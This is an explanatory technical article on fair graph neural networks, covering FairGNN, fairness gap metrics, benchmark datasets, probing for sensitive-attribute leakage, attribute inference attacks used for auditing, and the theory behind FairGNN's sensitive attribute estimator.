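# Fair graph neural networks: FairGNN, its relatives, and their reuse in other training pipelines

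## Graph neural networks and how they pick up sensitive attributes

A graph neural network (GNN) makes predictions from a graph, which is a set of nodes (such as people) and the edges between them (such as friendships). A fair GNN is one whose designers have changed the data, training or architecture so that its predictions depend less on a sensitive attribute such as race, gender, age or region. *Say No to the Discrimination* (Dai and Wang, 2021) introduced FairGNN, an early and much-reused method that trains the GNN against a second network that predicts the attribute.

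A GNN can infer a sensitive attribute that has been deleted from the data, because other attributes and a person's connections can both reveal it. For example, someone whose friends nearly all live in one region probably lives there too. A GNN combines both sources, so it can reconstruct the deleted attribute more accurately than a model that ignores the graph. A model's leakage is how well someone can recover the attribute from its internal representations or outputs.

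Most research on fair GNNs concerns node classification. Every node has attributes, and a few also have a label, such as whether a borrower defaulted. The model predicts the labels of the rest. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) calls the setting transductive when the unlabelled nodes are already in the graph during training, with their attributes and edges but not their labels.

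### One round of message passing

A GNN keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each node. At the start this vector holds the node's attributes. The network then updates all the vectors in rounds, and each round has two steps. The aggregate step condenses the vectors of a node's neighbours into a single vector, for instance by averaging them. The combine step merges the result with the node's own vector. For a node v with neighbours N(v), round k is

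$$a_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{AGGREGATE}\big(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\big), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{COMBINE}\big(h_v^{(k-1)}, a_v^{(k)}\big).$$

After one round, a node's vector reflects its neighbours, and after two, it also reflects its neighbours' neighbours. A final layer turns the vector into a probability for the label, and training adjusts the weights in all these steps until the predictions fit the known labels.

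The GNN that produces the vectors inside a larger method is the backbone, or encoder. Four backbones recur in this literature, and they differ mainly in how they aggregate, as Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, sets out:

- GCN (graph convolutional network) takes an average with fixed weights that depend only on how many neighbours each node has.
- GAT (graph attention network) learns a weight for each neighbour, so that some count more than others.
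- GraphSAGE samples a fixed number of neighbours and places their summary alongside the node's own vector instead of blending the two.
- GIN (graph isomorphism network) adds the neighbours' vectors up, which preserves how many there were, and passes the sum through a small neural network.

The usual comparison is with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network that uses the node attributes and ignores the edges.

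### Two gaps between groups

Researchers mostly measure unfairness with two numbers. Write ŷ for the prediction, y for the true label and s for the sensitive attribute, each either 0 or 1. The statistical parity gap compares how often the two groups receive a positive prediction:

$$\Delta_{SP} = |r_0 - r_1|, \qquad r_g = \Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=g).$$

Here g is 0 or 1, and r_g is the share of group g that receives a positive prediction.

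The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison only among people whose true label is positive:

$$\Delta_{EO} = |t_0 - t_1|, \qquad t_g = \Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=g,\ y=1).$$

Suppose a bank's model scores two groups of 100 applicants and approves those it predicts will repay. It approves 60 people in group A and 45 in group B, so ΔSP is 15 percentage points. In group A, 50 people would repay, and the model approves 40 of them, or 80%. In group B, 40 would repay, and the model approves 30 of them, or 75%. ΔEO is therefore 5 points. A model that made no mistakes would approve 50 and 40 people, giving a ΔEO of zero but a ΔSP of 10 points. Both measures are absolute values, so neither shows which group has the lower rate.

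### Why averaging sharpens a group signal

People tend to connect with people like themselves, which is called homophily. *Fairness-Aware Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) measures it as the share of edges that join two nodes with the same value of the sensitive attribute. Homophily matters because of how the aggregate step affects noise.

Suppose two groups are the same size and each person has one attribute equal to s plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2. Here s is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, so the group means are 2 apart, or one standard deviation. Guessing each person's group from the sign of this attribute would be right about 69% of the time.

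If each person's value is now replaced with the average over 10 neighbours, each with a 90% chance of belonging to the same group as that person, the group means become +0.8 and −0.8, because a few neighbours come from the other group. The gap between the means falls from 2 to 1.6, but the noise falls much further. A single neighbour's value has a variance of 4 from the noise and 0.36 from the uncertainty about the neighbour's group. Averaging ten such values cuts the total of 4.36 to 0.436, a standard deviation of 0.66. The gap is now 1.6 / 0.66, or about 2.4 standard deviations, and guessing a person's group by sign succeeds about 89% of the time, even though the model was never given anyone's group.

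The combine step adds the person's own value, which raises the figure slightly, to 2.6 if that value is weighted the same as each neighbour's. A second round of pure averaging would raise the figure from 2.4 to about 5 if no two neighbours shared a friend. In real networks, friends share many friends, so the second round raises it less.

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *FMP*, proved a general version of this result. Let d be the share of group A among the neighbours of an A member, minus the share of group A among the neighbours of a B member. In the example d is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Let n be the typical number of neighbours, where the proof counts the node itself as one of them and takes the smaller figure if the groups differ. Averaging strengthens the group signal whenever

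$$d^2 n > 1.$$

The proof assumes normally distributed attributes with the same spread in both groups, and edges that form independently at random, unlike friendships. It measures the signal only by an upper bound on the mutual information between s and the attributes. Still, the condition shows that a preference for one's own group does not always make a GNN less fair, contrary to a common intuition. If only 60% of the ten neighbours came from the same group, d²n would be 0.4, and the gap in the worked example would shrink from 1.0 to about 0.6 standard deviations, so averaging would blur the groups. Larger and denser graphs satisfy the condition more easily, because n grows while d stays roughly constant.

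Since d is squared, its sign makes no difference. A network in which 90% of edges cross between groups separates them as cleanly as one in which 90% stay inside. *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods* (2022) found a similar pattern in synthetic graphs with balanced labels and groups, where only aggregation could cause a disparity. Disparities were most common when same-group edges made up at least 80% or at most 20% of the total. While homophily stayed high, weakening the link between the attributes and s to a quarter of its original strength left most of the fairness gaps unchanged or only a couple of points smaller.

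The overall share of same-group edges only roughly indicates where the signal about the sensitive attribute travels. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) argues that a same-group edge matters more when it touches a node with many connections, because that node feeds into many other nodes' averages, or when it belongs to a triangle, because repeated rounds pass the same signal back and forth.

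A sharp group signal leads to unequal predictions only if the model learns to use it, which happens when the signal helps fit the labels. It helps when the two groups have different rates of positive labels, or when past discrimination shaped the labels. Aggregation changes how easily the model can exploit such a pattern.

### The six datasets

Nearly all the evidence on fair GNNs comes from a few small public graphs. Dai and Wang assembled three of them from real social links. Two, Pokec-z and Pokec-n, are samples from an anonymised 2012 copy of the Slovak social network Pokec. Each covers users from two major regions of a province. The region is the sensitive attribute, and the task is to predict the user's working field, reduced to two classes. The third, NBA, combines basketball players' statistics from the 2016–17 season with the players' Twitter relationships. None of the three datasets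 involves a decision that anyone would use such a model to make about a person.

*Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik, 2021) builds graphs with more realistic stakes from tables about bank clients (German), criminal defendants (Recidivism, which other papers call Bail) and credit card holders (Credit). The edges, however, are artificial. Agarwal and colleagues computed a similarity score for every pair of people from their attributes and connected the pairs whose score reached a set fraction of the maximum (80% for German, 60% for Recidivism and 70% for Credit). An edge therefore mostly repeats information that the attributes already contain. Agarwal and colleagues call the Recidivism classes "bail" and "no bail", but *FairMILE* (2022) describes the task as predicting whether the defendant will commit a violent crime.

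| Dataset | Nodes | Label | Sensitive attribute | Source of edges | Same-group edges | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 67,797 users | Working field | Region | Social network | 95% | 54% |
| Pokec-n | 66,569 users | Working field | Region | Social network | 95% | 59% |
| NBA | 403 players | Salary above median | US or overseas | Twitter | 72% | 61% |
| German | 1,000 clients | Good or bad credit risk | Gender | Similarity | 80% | 57% |
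| Bail / Recidivism | 18,876 defendants | Bail or no bail | Race | Similarity | 52% | 50% |
| Credit | 30,000 card holders | Default or not | Age (up to 25, over 25) | Similarity | 96% | 84% |

The same-group shares for Pokec and NBA come from Jiang and colleagues. Those for the other three are calculated by adding up the edge types listed in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2024). The last column gives the share expected if edges ignored the groups, p² + (1 − p)², where p is the larger group's share of the nodes. Credit has the highest same-group share of the six graphs, but 91% of its card holders are over 25, so most edges would join two of them even if edges ignored age. In Bail, edges are almost unrelated to race.

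These columns also allow a rough check of the d²n condition, since d is approximately the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess. A Pokec-z user has about 18 neighbours and d is about 0.9, so d²n is around 14, and averaging should sharpen the regional signal a great deal. For NBA, d is only about 0.3, but players have about 53 links each, so d²n is still between 4 and 5. For Bail, d²n is below 0.1, so if a GNN is less fair than an MLP there, same-race clustering is an unlikely explanation.

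Edge counts for the same dataset differ between papers, which matters for reproducing results. For Pokec-z, Dai and Wang give 882,765 edges and Qian and colleagues give 617,958. Merging two-way links into one edge could explain the difference. For German, Bail and Credit, the counts of Agarwal and colleagues exceed those of Qian and colleagues by exactly half the number of nodes, which would result from counting each node's link to itself as half an edge.

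### The experiment that motivated FairGNN

Before proposing their method, Dai and Wang tested whether GNNs are less fair than models that don't use a graph. They trained an MLP, a GCN, a GAT and a hybrid they call MLP-e, using 500 labelled nodes for each Pokec dataset and 100 for NBA. MLP-e is an MLP that receives each node's ordinary attributes plus a description of its position in the graph, which a separate algorithm, DeepWalk, computes from the edges. The table gives averages over five runs, with accuracy in percent and the gaps in percentage points.

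| Dataset | Measure | MLP | MLP-e | GCN | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | Accuracy | 65.3 | 68.6 | 70.2 | 70.4 |
| | ΔSP | 3.8 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| | ΔEO | 2.2 | 4.0 | 9.1 | 8.4 |
| Pokec-n | Accuracy | 63.1 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 70.3 |
| | ΔSP | 3.3 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| | ΔEO | 7.1 | 9.9 | 12.8 | 12.0 |
| NBA | Accuracy | 63.6 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 71.9 |
| | ΔSP | 6.0 | 10.9 | 7.9 | 10.2 |
| | ΔEO | 6.1 | 8.8 | 17.8 | 15.9 |

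On Pokec-z, moving from an MLP to a GCN raises accuracy by 4.9 points and multiplies ΔSP by 2.6. Pokec-n follows the same pattern, but its MLP already has a ΔEO of 7.1, so a good part of the disparity comes from the attributes alone.

MLP-e does no message passing, yet its ΔSP on Pokec-n is within a point of the GCN's, and on NBA it is the highest of the four models. Information about a node's position in the network is enough to widen the gap, so replacing the aggregate step with another step that uses the edges might not remove the problem.

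The NBA figures are weaker evidence. The GCN's ΔSP there is 7.9 (standard deviation 1.3 across runs) and the MLP's is 6.0 (standard deviation 1.5), so the two ranges overlap. The difference in ΔEO is much larger but rests on very few people. The test set is half of the 403 players and includes roughly 53 from overseas. If about half of those 53 earn more than the median, a single player moves the group's rate by nearly 4 points.

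Dai and Wang concluded that the graph structure aggravates discrimination, and their results on Pokec support that. The claim has held up less well in general. Qian and colleagues later tuned the same kinds of model more thoroughly on all six datasets, and the plain MLP often matched or beat the GNNs.

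## Measuring leakage and choosing a fairness criterion

Debiasing a GNN takes work and often costs some accuracy, so the first job is to find out how unfair an ordinary model is on the data at hand, and in what way. That takes a few short training runs:

1. Train an MLP and a plain GNN, using the same labelled nodes and several random seeds.
2. Record accuracy, ΔSP and ΔEO for both, along with each group's true and false positive rates. Any increase from the MLP to the GNN comes from the edges.
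3. Record the same numbers for a classifier that gives every node the most common label. Its gaps are zero, and on lopsided data its accuracy is hard to beat.
4. Freeze the GNN and collect the vector it produces for each node. Then train a probe, a new classifier whose only task is to predict s from those vectors, and test it on nodes held out from its training.
5. Train the same probe on the raw attributes, as a control.

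Plain accuracy is a poor score for a probe when the groups differ in size. On Credit, a probe that always answers "over 25" is right 91% of the time. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in the two groups, avoids this problem. So does AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50% and an AUROC of 0.5.

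### Leakage without disparity, and the reverse

A probe can find information about s in a model's representations that ΔSP and ΔEO miss, because those gaps measure only differences in the model's predictions. Suppose each node's vector has two entries, s itself and an estimate of the label that is unrelated to s. If the final layer puts no weight on the first entry, both gaps can be zero while a probe recovers s perfectly. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) give a milder example in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, where they trained chest X-ray models to detect edema. After they pushed the representations of male and female patients towards the same distribution, ΔSP was 1 point, but their strongest probe still predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.62.

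The reverse cannot happen with ΔSP, because the model's own prediction is already a crude probe. Guess that everyone with a positive prediction belongs to the group with the higher positive rate, say group 1. The guess is right for a share r₁ of group 1 and 1 − r₀ of group 0, so its balanced accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(r_1 + 1 - r_0) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_{SP}.$$

A ΔSP of 20 points guarantees that some probe reaches at least 60%. If the best possible probe reached only 52%, ΔSP could not exceed 4 points. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that, in general, the groups' predictions cannot differ more than their representations do.

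This protection does not extend to error rates. On Dutch, a tabular benchmark, Parikh and colleagues first removed half the positive examples from the group that had fewer of them, to widen the difference in base rates (the shares of positive examples). Aligning the two groups' representations then cut the strongest probe's AUROC from 0.77 to 0.52 and ΔSP from 30 points to 1. But the equalised odds gap, which covers false positive rates as well as true positive rates, rose from 5 points to 31. If two groups have the same distribution of representations but different base rates, some of one group's positives must have the same representations as some of the other group's negatives, and the model will misclassify one or the other.

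Probing each label group separately can detect this. Parikh and colleagues did so and got an AUROC of 0.79 on the aligned representations. So a probe trained on everyone is the right check for statistical parity, and a probe trained within each label is the right check for equal opportunity or equalised odds.

### Why the training adversary is a poor judge

Many fair GNNs, including FairGNN, train the encoder against an adversary that tries to predict s, but the adversary's failure does not prove that s is gone. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks on tweets to predict sentiment, or whether the tweet mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to recover the author's race, gender or age. When the task was sentiment and the attribute was race, the adversary ended at 49.0% accuracy, no better than chance. They then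 froze the encoder and trained a new network with the adversary's architecture to predict race from the same tweets. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

| Task and attribute | Fresh probe, no adversary in training | Fresh probe after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
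| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Most of the gender and age leakage remained. The fresh network was no larger than the adversary, but it trained on the output of a fixed encoder. The encoder changes constantly during adversarial training, so 50% accuracy shows only that this particular adversary has not adapted to the current encoder. Elazar and Goldberg also tried wider adversaries, heavier weights on the adversarial loss and several adversaries at once. Each reduced the leakage, but none eliminated it.

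An adversary can also miss leakage on other kinds of data. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), the adversary's signal faded during training, yet a logistic regression fitted afterwards still recovered considerable information about the attribute. The measured leakage also depends on the probe's capacity. *FairSplit* (2026) divides an embedding into a "fair" part and a "sensitive" part. On image features, a linear probe scored only 50–64% on the fair part, but a probe with two hidden layers recovered the attribute in every setting. The linear probe alone would have missed the leakage in some of those representations.

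A reasonable standard is to follow Parikh and colleagues, who trained several kinds of probe on held-out representations (a logistic regression, a gradient-boosted tree and three MLPs) and reported the highest score. The probe's training data also matters. If 80% of positive tweets come from men, a probe can score well on gender by detecting sentiment in the vector, so Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested their probes on data in which the task label and the protected attribute were unrelated.

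### Attacks on fair GNNs

Privacy researchers call much the same test an attribute inference attack. *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Graph Embedding* (2020) showed that an attacker who holds a GNN's node embeddings can infer attributes such as gender or location. The control in step 5 matters here because an attacker could have recovered some of this information without the model. *Does Black-box Attribute Inference Attacks on Graph Neural Networks Constitute Privacy Risk?* (2023) found that attacks using only a GNN's outputs generally recovered no more than standard methods for filling in missing values.

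Studies disagree on whether debiasing reduces this leakage. *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy* (2022) concludes that a model with statistical parity also resists attribute inference, but has lower utility. *Fairness and/or Privacy on Social Graphs* (2025) applied privacy attacks to adversarially debiased GNNs and found no significant overall change in leakage. The choice of architecture had a larger effect. The two results are compatible if the attacker sees only the model's outputs in the first case and more than the outputs in the second. Parity limits what predictions reveal about s, as the balanced-accuracy formula shows, but it doesn't limit how much information about s the hidden layers contain.

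Song and Palanisamy (2024) test their own debiasing method, MAPPING, this way. It cleans the node attributes and removes some edges before any GNN is trained on them. The attacker gets the cleaned graph, the task labels and the true sensitive attributes of between 0.3% and 20% of the nodes, and trains a one-layer GCN to infer the rest. On synthetic graphs, cleaning both the attributes and the edges lowered attack accuracy by about 10%. They compare MAPPING with FairGNN on accuracy and the two gaps but do not attack FairGNN's representations, so their results don't show how much s remains in FairGNN's encoder.

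### Taipan: inferring several attributes at once

*Taipan*, a later paper by the same researchers (Song and Palanisamy, 2026), no longer assumes that the attacker knows anyone's sensitive attributes in the target graph. The attacker has the target graph's edges and remaining attributes, plus a separate auxiliary graph with known sensitive attributes, and never queries a model. The main experiments split each dataset in half, using one half as the auxiliary graph and the other as the target.

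Taipan treats each sensitive attribute as a prediction task and trains all the tasks together. It first measures how similar the attributes are on the auxiliary graph and groups the similar ones. It then builds small GNNs, some for all tasks, some for one group of tasks and some for a single task. Gating networks control how much each task uses each GNN. This lets marital status help predict age, for example, without forcing unrelated attributes to share every GNN.

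The second stage adapts the attack to the target graph. Taipan freezes the GNNs and adjusts only a small set of learned vectors attached to them. It treats its confident predictions on the target nodes as true labels. For the remaining nodes, it compares their embeddings with the average embedding of each class and trains towards a clear decision.

The table shows how often the attack got all of a person's attributes right, with GraphSAGE as the encoder. The attributes are marital status and age for Credit; marital status, age and gender for German; and region, gender and age for the Pokec graphs. The last two columns give the AUROC averaged over the attributes.

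| Dataset | All right: guessing from frequencies | All right: one model per attribute | All right: Taipan | AUROC: one model per attribute | AUROC: Taipan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 26.0% | 35.2% | 60.0% | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Credit | 41.6% | 50.4% | 53.8% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Pokec-n | 21.7% | 48.7% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Pokec-z | 18.4% | 49.2% | 56.3% | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Taipan is better at reconstructing whole profiles, but separate models have a higher average AUROC on three of the four graphs. Someone auditing a single attribute can use an ordinary classifier. The attack also needs a closely related auxiliary graph. With Credit as the auxiliary graph and German as the target, its average AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.54, little better than guessing.

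Song and Palanisamy also trained ordinary GNNs on the same graphs and measured their gaps. On German, ΔSP for the three attributes ranged from 17 to 28 points with a GCN, but was below 4 points with GraphSAGE and below 3 with GIN. Taipan's average AUROC on German changed much less with the encoder. It was 0.70 with a GCN, 0.73 with GraphSAGE and 0.67 with GIN. On Pokec-z, ΔSP for one attribute was 9 points with a GCN and 70 with GraphSAGE. They conclude that the two standard gaps do not reliably capture the bias in a graph, and propose Taipan as an auditing tool.

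The mismatch is less surprising because the two numbers describe different things. A gap is calculated for one trained model and one label, and it changes with the encoder, the threshold and the random seed. Taipan doesn't use that model, so its score measures how much the graph itself leaks. Its results are good evidence that data can be unsafe to share even when ΔSP is small, but they don't show that ΔSP is an inaccurate measure of unequal treatment, its only intended use.

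In some cases, debiased graphs leaked nearly as much as the originals. When Song and Palanisamy ran Taipan on graphs that MAPPING had cleaned, the average AUROC on Pokec-z was 0.80, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 on the original graphs, depending on the encoder. On Credit, it fell from 0.60–0.66 to 0.54. Their results table labels these rows "FairGNN", but the text makes clear that MAPPING produced the graphs, so the figures don't measure FairGNN's leakage.

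### The price of parity when base rates differ

Suppose 60 of the 100 people in group A are truly positive, and 40 of the 100 in group B. A perfect classifier approves exactly those people, so ΔSP is 20 points and ΔEO is zero. To bring ΔSP to zero, the classifier has to start making mistakes, and there are several ways to do it:

| Positive rate in both groups | Mistakes | Accuracy | ΔEO | False positive rate in B |
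|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 false positives in B | 90% | 0 | 33% |
| 50% | 10 false negatives in A, 10 false positives in B | 90% | 17 points | 17% |
| 40% | 20 false negatives in A | 90% | 33 points | 0% |

All three have perfect parity and the same accuracy, but their errors fall on different people. Only the middle row has equal error rates in the two groups, which *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) calls accuracy parity.

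No cleverer method could do better than 90% here. Write π for a group's base rate and Err for its error rate. Zhao and Gordon proved that for any classifier

$$\mathrm{Err}_A + \mathrm{Err}_B \;\ge\; |\pi_A - \pi_B| - \Delta_{SP}.$$

Each mistake changes a group's number of positive predictions by one, so a group's error rate is at least the distance between its base rate and its positive prediction rate. When ΔSP is zero, both groups have the same positive prediction rate, so these distances add up to at least the difference in base rates. At least one group therefore has an error rate of half that difference or more.

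The bound weights the groups equally, whereas overall accuracy gives larger groups more weight. In Credit, for example, younger card holders make up 9% of the data. If the base rates differed by 20 points and all the errors fell on this group, one in five of its members would get the wrong result, but overall accuracy would drop by less than 2 points.

The bound may have no effect on models that already make many mistakes. Zhao and Gordon tested adversarial debiasing on Adult, a census dataset in which 31% of men and 11% of women earn over $50,000. The plain network's error rates for men and women summed to 27.5 points, already above the 19.7-point minimum for full parity. A moderate adversarial weight cut ΔSP from 18.9 to 3.2 points and raised overall error only from 15.7% to 16.6%. A weight ten times larger lowered ΔSP by another 0.4 points and raised the error to 20.1%.

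### Parity through false positives

Raising the lower group's rate, as in the first row of the table above, can be taken to the extreme of predicting positive for everyone. Such a classifier has a ΔSP and ΔEO of zero but is useless. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *FairGSE*, found that several published fair GNNs come close to predicting positive for everyone on the Credit dataset, where 78% of the labels are positive. All the models below use a GCN encoder.

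| Model | Accuracy | False positive rate | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 75.7% | 46.0% | 14.6 | 12.3 |
| FairVGNN | 70.8% | 90.7% | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| FairGP | 78.0% | 84.7% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| FairSIN | 77.9% | 99.8% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| FairGSE | 75.1% | 41.5% | 5.1 | 3.4 |

FairSIN's false positive rate is so high that it gives almost every card holder with a negative label a positive prediction. Its accuracy is 77.9% and its F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) is 87.6%, while the all-positive classifier from step 3 would score about 78% and about 87.6%. Judged only by accuracy and the two gaps, FairSIN looks fairer and more accurate than the plain GCN.

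Ye and colleagues' FairGSE adjusts edge weights so that nodes receive a more even mix of messages from the two groups. A second loss keeps the new graph close to the original. On Credit, FairGSE has the lowest false positive rate of the nine models they compare, though its ΔSP of 5.1 is well above that of the models that approve nearly everyone. The problem is much smaller on the two Pokec graphs, where the labels are roughly balanced. FairSIN's false positive rate on Pokec-n was 23.9%, lower than the plain GCN's 27.1%.

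### Choosing a criterion

Statistical parity makes most sense when the labels are suspect. If past discrimination decided who received a positive label, some of the errors in Zhao and Gordon's bound are disagreements with that discrimination, and avoiding them doesn't make the model better. Parity also requires little loss of accuracy when the groups' base rates are close. When the labels are reliable and the base rates differ, parity forces a model to misclassify some people whom an accurate model would classify correctly.

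Equal opportunity is a good fit when the labels are reliable and a positive prediction brings a benefit, such as a loan, so that the main harm is refusing someone who qualifies. It ignores false positives. Where those also matter, as in bail decisions, equalised odds is the better choice because it compares both error rates. Neither criterion helps if the labels are biased, because both measure errors against those labels. Some users need calibration, which means that in every group, 70% of the people given a 70% risk turn out to have the predicted outcome. When base rates differ, no imperfect model can satisfy both calibration and equalised odds.

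Experiments by Parikh and colleagues favour conditioning on the label, with some exceptions. Aligning representations across whole groups widened the equalised odds gap on four of their seven tasks and narrowed it on the other three. On the five tabular tasks, it also lowered the main-prediction AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19, whereas aligning representations separately within each label kept it within 0.03 of the unconstrained model. Label-conditional alignment also held up better when models trained on data with equal base rates were tested on data with a wide difference. ΔSP under whole-group alignment grew from 2 to 19 points, while the equalised odds gap under label-conditional alignment stayed at 5 points or less. An organisation that adopts statistical parity should therefore measure it again whenever its population shifts.

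No decision about a person depends on the prediction in Pokec, so neither ΔSP nor ΔEO has an obvious justification there. It is more natural to ask whether the model works equally well for both regions. *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a measure of this, the largest difference in predictive performance between any two groups.

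## Estimating sensitive attributes that are missing

Measuring the gaps requires the true value of s, and so does training an adversary to predict it. These values are often scarce because people leave sensitive details out of profiles and forms, and privacy laws restrict their collection. Dai and Wang cite a survey in which only 14% of teenage Facebook users made their complete profiles public.

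Dai and Wang reproduced this scarcity in their experiments. On Pokec-z, FairGNN trains with the true region of 200 of the 67,797 users, or 0.3%. It also uses 200 known sensitive values on Pokec-n, and 50 on NBA. Dai and Wang drew these nodes at random, separately from the nodes with task labels, so only one or two of the 500 labelled users in Pokec-z would be expected to have a known region too. A method that needs both values for the same person would have almost nothing to learn from.

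### How FairGNN fills the gap

FairGNN includes a second network, the sensitive attribute estimator, which guesses s from the graph. It is a GCN with one hidden layer of 128 units, and its output ŝ for a node v is the probability that s is 1. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss over V_S, the set of nodes with a known attribute:

$$\mathcal{L}_E = -\frac{1}{|V_S|}\sum_{v \in V_S}\big[s_v \log \hat{s}_v + (1-s_v)\log(1-\hat{s}_v)\big].$$

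FairGNN keeps the true sensitive attribute value for nodes in V_S and uses ŝ for all the others. This gives the adversary and the covariance constraint a value for every node instead of for only 200. The constraint penalises covariance between ŝ and the predicted score.

Averaging over neighbours makes a user's region easier to guess, which helps the estimator but also makes GNNs unfair. The known regions are too sparse to help directly. A Pokec-z user has about 18 neighbours, but only about one user in 19 has a neighbour whose region is known. The estimator therefore has to learn which averaged attributes go with which region and apply that across the graph.

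Dai and Wang keep the estimator separate from the classifier because the classifier's representations should lose information about s, while the estimator needs that information. They first train the estimator alone, so that its estimates are better than random before anything depends on them. They then train all the networks together, including the estimator. To make adversarial training more stable, they use ŝ in the adversary's loss as a probability (a soft label) instead of rounding it to 0 or 1. A node with ŝ = 0.55 therefore has little influence on the adversary in either direction, whereas rounding would treat it as if it were definitely in group 1.

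### How accurate the estimator has to be

On Pokec-z, Dai and Wang replaced the GCN estimator with an MLP, which ignores the edges. The estimator's AUC (also called AUROC) fell from 0.80 to 0.69, but the final ΔSP was only slightly worse. ΔSP rose much more when they removed the estimator and trained the adversary on only the 200 known attributes, which suggests that even inaccurate estimates for the remaining users help reduce bias.

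They also tested FairGAT as the number of known attributes increased from 200 to 3,000. Its ΔSP stayed low throughout, and its classification performance rose slightly. When few attributes were known, FairGAT without the estimator had large gaps. So did ALFR-e, an older adversarial method to which they added DeepWalk embeddings describing each node's position.

Pokec is a favourable case, however, because its edges mostly connect users from the same region. In a graph like Bail, neighbours would add little to an estimator's guess of race. Dai and Wang did not test that kind of graph.

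### Why a rough guess can be enough

Dai and Wang prove a theorem that explains these results. Let h be a node's final representation, from which the classifier computes its prediction ŷ. Suppose training has succeeded on the guessed groups, so that h has the same distribution whether ŝ is 1 or 0. The theorem states that h then also has the same distribution in the true groups, and the classifier satisfies statistical parity, under two conditions:

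- Independence: within each true group, ŝ and h are independent, so p(ŝ, h | s) = p(ŝ | s) p(h | s).
- Informativeness: the guess carries some information about s, so p(s=1 | ŝ=1) ≠ p(s=1 | ŝ=0).

For the proof, write a for p(s=1 | ŝ=1) and b for p(s=1 | ŝ=0). Each guessed group is a mixture of true members of group 1 and group 0. By independence, the members of a true group have the same distribution of h whichever guessed group they land in, so

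$$p(h \mid \hat{s}=1) = a\,p(h \mid s=1) + (1-a)\,p(h \mid s=0),$$
$$p(h \mid \hat{s}=0) = b\,p(h \mid s=1) + (1-b)\,p(h \mid s=0).$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

$$p(h \mid \hat{s}=1) - p(h \mid \hat{s}=0) = (a-b)\,\big[p(h \mid s=1) - p(h \mid s=0)\big].$$

The left side is zero because training has succeeded on the guessed groups. Informativeness means a − b is not zero, so the bracket must be zero. The true groups therefore have the same distribution of h, and since ŷ depends only on h, they have the same rate of positive predictions.

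Applied to positive predictions, the last equation also implies that the ΔSP between the guessed groups is |a − b| times the true ΔSP. If training leaves a gap of 3 points on ŝ, the true gap is 5 points when a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, and 15 points when a is 0.6 and b is 0.4. An inaccurate estimator is therefore harmless only at exact parity, which real training does not reach. This may be why the MLP estimator did slightly worse.

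### A counterexample to independence

Informativeness is easy to satisfy, and pretraining the estimator is meant to ensure it. Independence is a much stronger condition. Dai and Wang argue that it generally holds because the estimator and the classifier share no parameters, but both networks take the same attributes and edges as input, so their outputs can still be dependent.

Consider 100 people in each true group, and let h be a single number, 0 or 1, that is also the prediction. The estimator divides them as follows:

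| True group | h | People | Guessed ŝ = 1 | Guessed ŝ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 1 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| s = 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| s = 0 | 1 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| s = 0 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 50 |

The estimator is 80% accurate: it is right for 80 of the 100 people in each true group. Each guessed group also contains 100 people, 50 of whom have h = 1. An adversary that sees only ŝ can therefore do no better than chance, and the covariance between ŝ and the prediction is zero. Yet 60% of the true group 1 and 40% of the true group 0 have h = 1, so the true ΔSP is 20 points.

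Independence fails because the estimator's mistakes depend on h. In group 1, it correctly classifies everyone with h = 0 but only two thirds of those with h = 1. The 20 people it wrongly assigns to group 0 all have h = 1, so they raise the positive rate of the estimated group 0.

Suppose a lender has historically favoured group 0. An estimator is most likely to mistake members of group 1 for members of group 0 when their attributes or friends resemble those of group 0, and a classifier is also most likely to approve these people. Equalising approval rates between the guessed groups could then leave the true group 0 with too few approvals.

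FairGNN's training objective adds another risk because, as Dai and Wang write it, the estimator's parameters are trained to minimise the whole objective, including the covariance constraint. The estimator can therefore lower that penalty by changing its guesses, without any change in the classifier. Its own loss penalises wrong guesses only on the 200 nodes whose sensitive attribute is known, so its guesses for the other 67,597 can become less accurate without raising that loss. An implementation can prevent this by treating ŝ as a constant in the fairness penalties.

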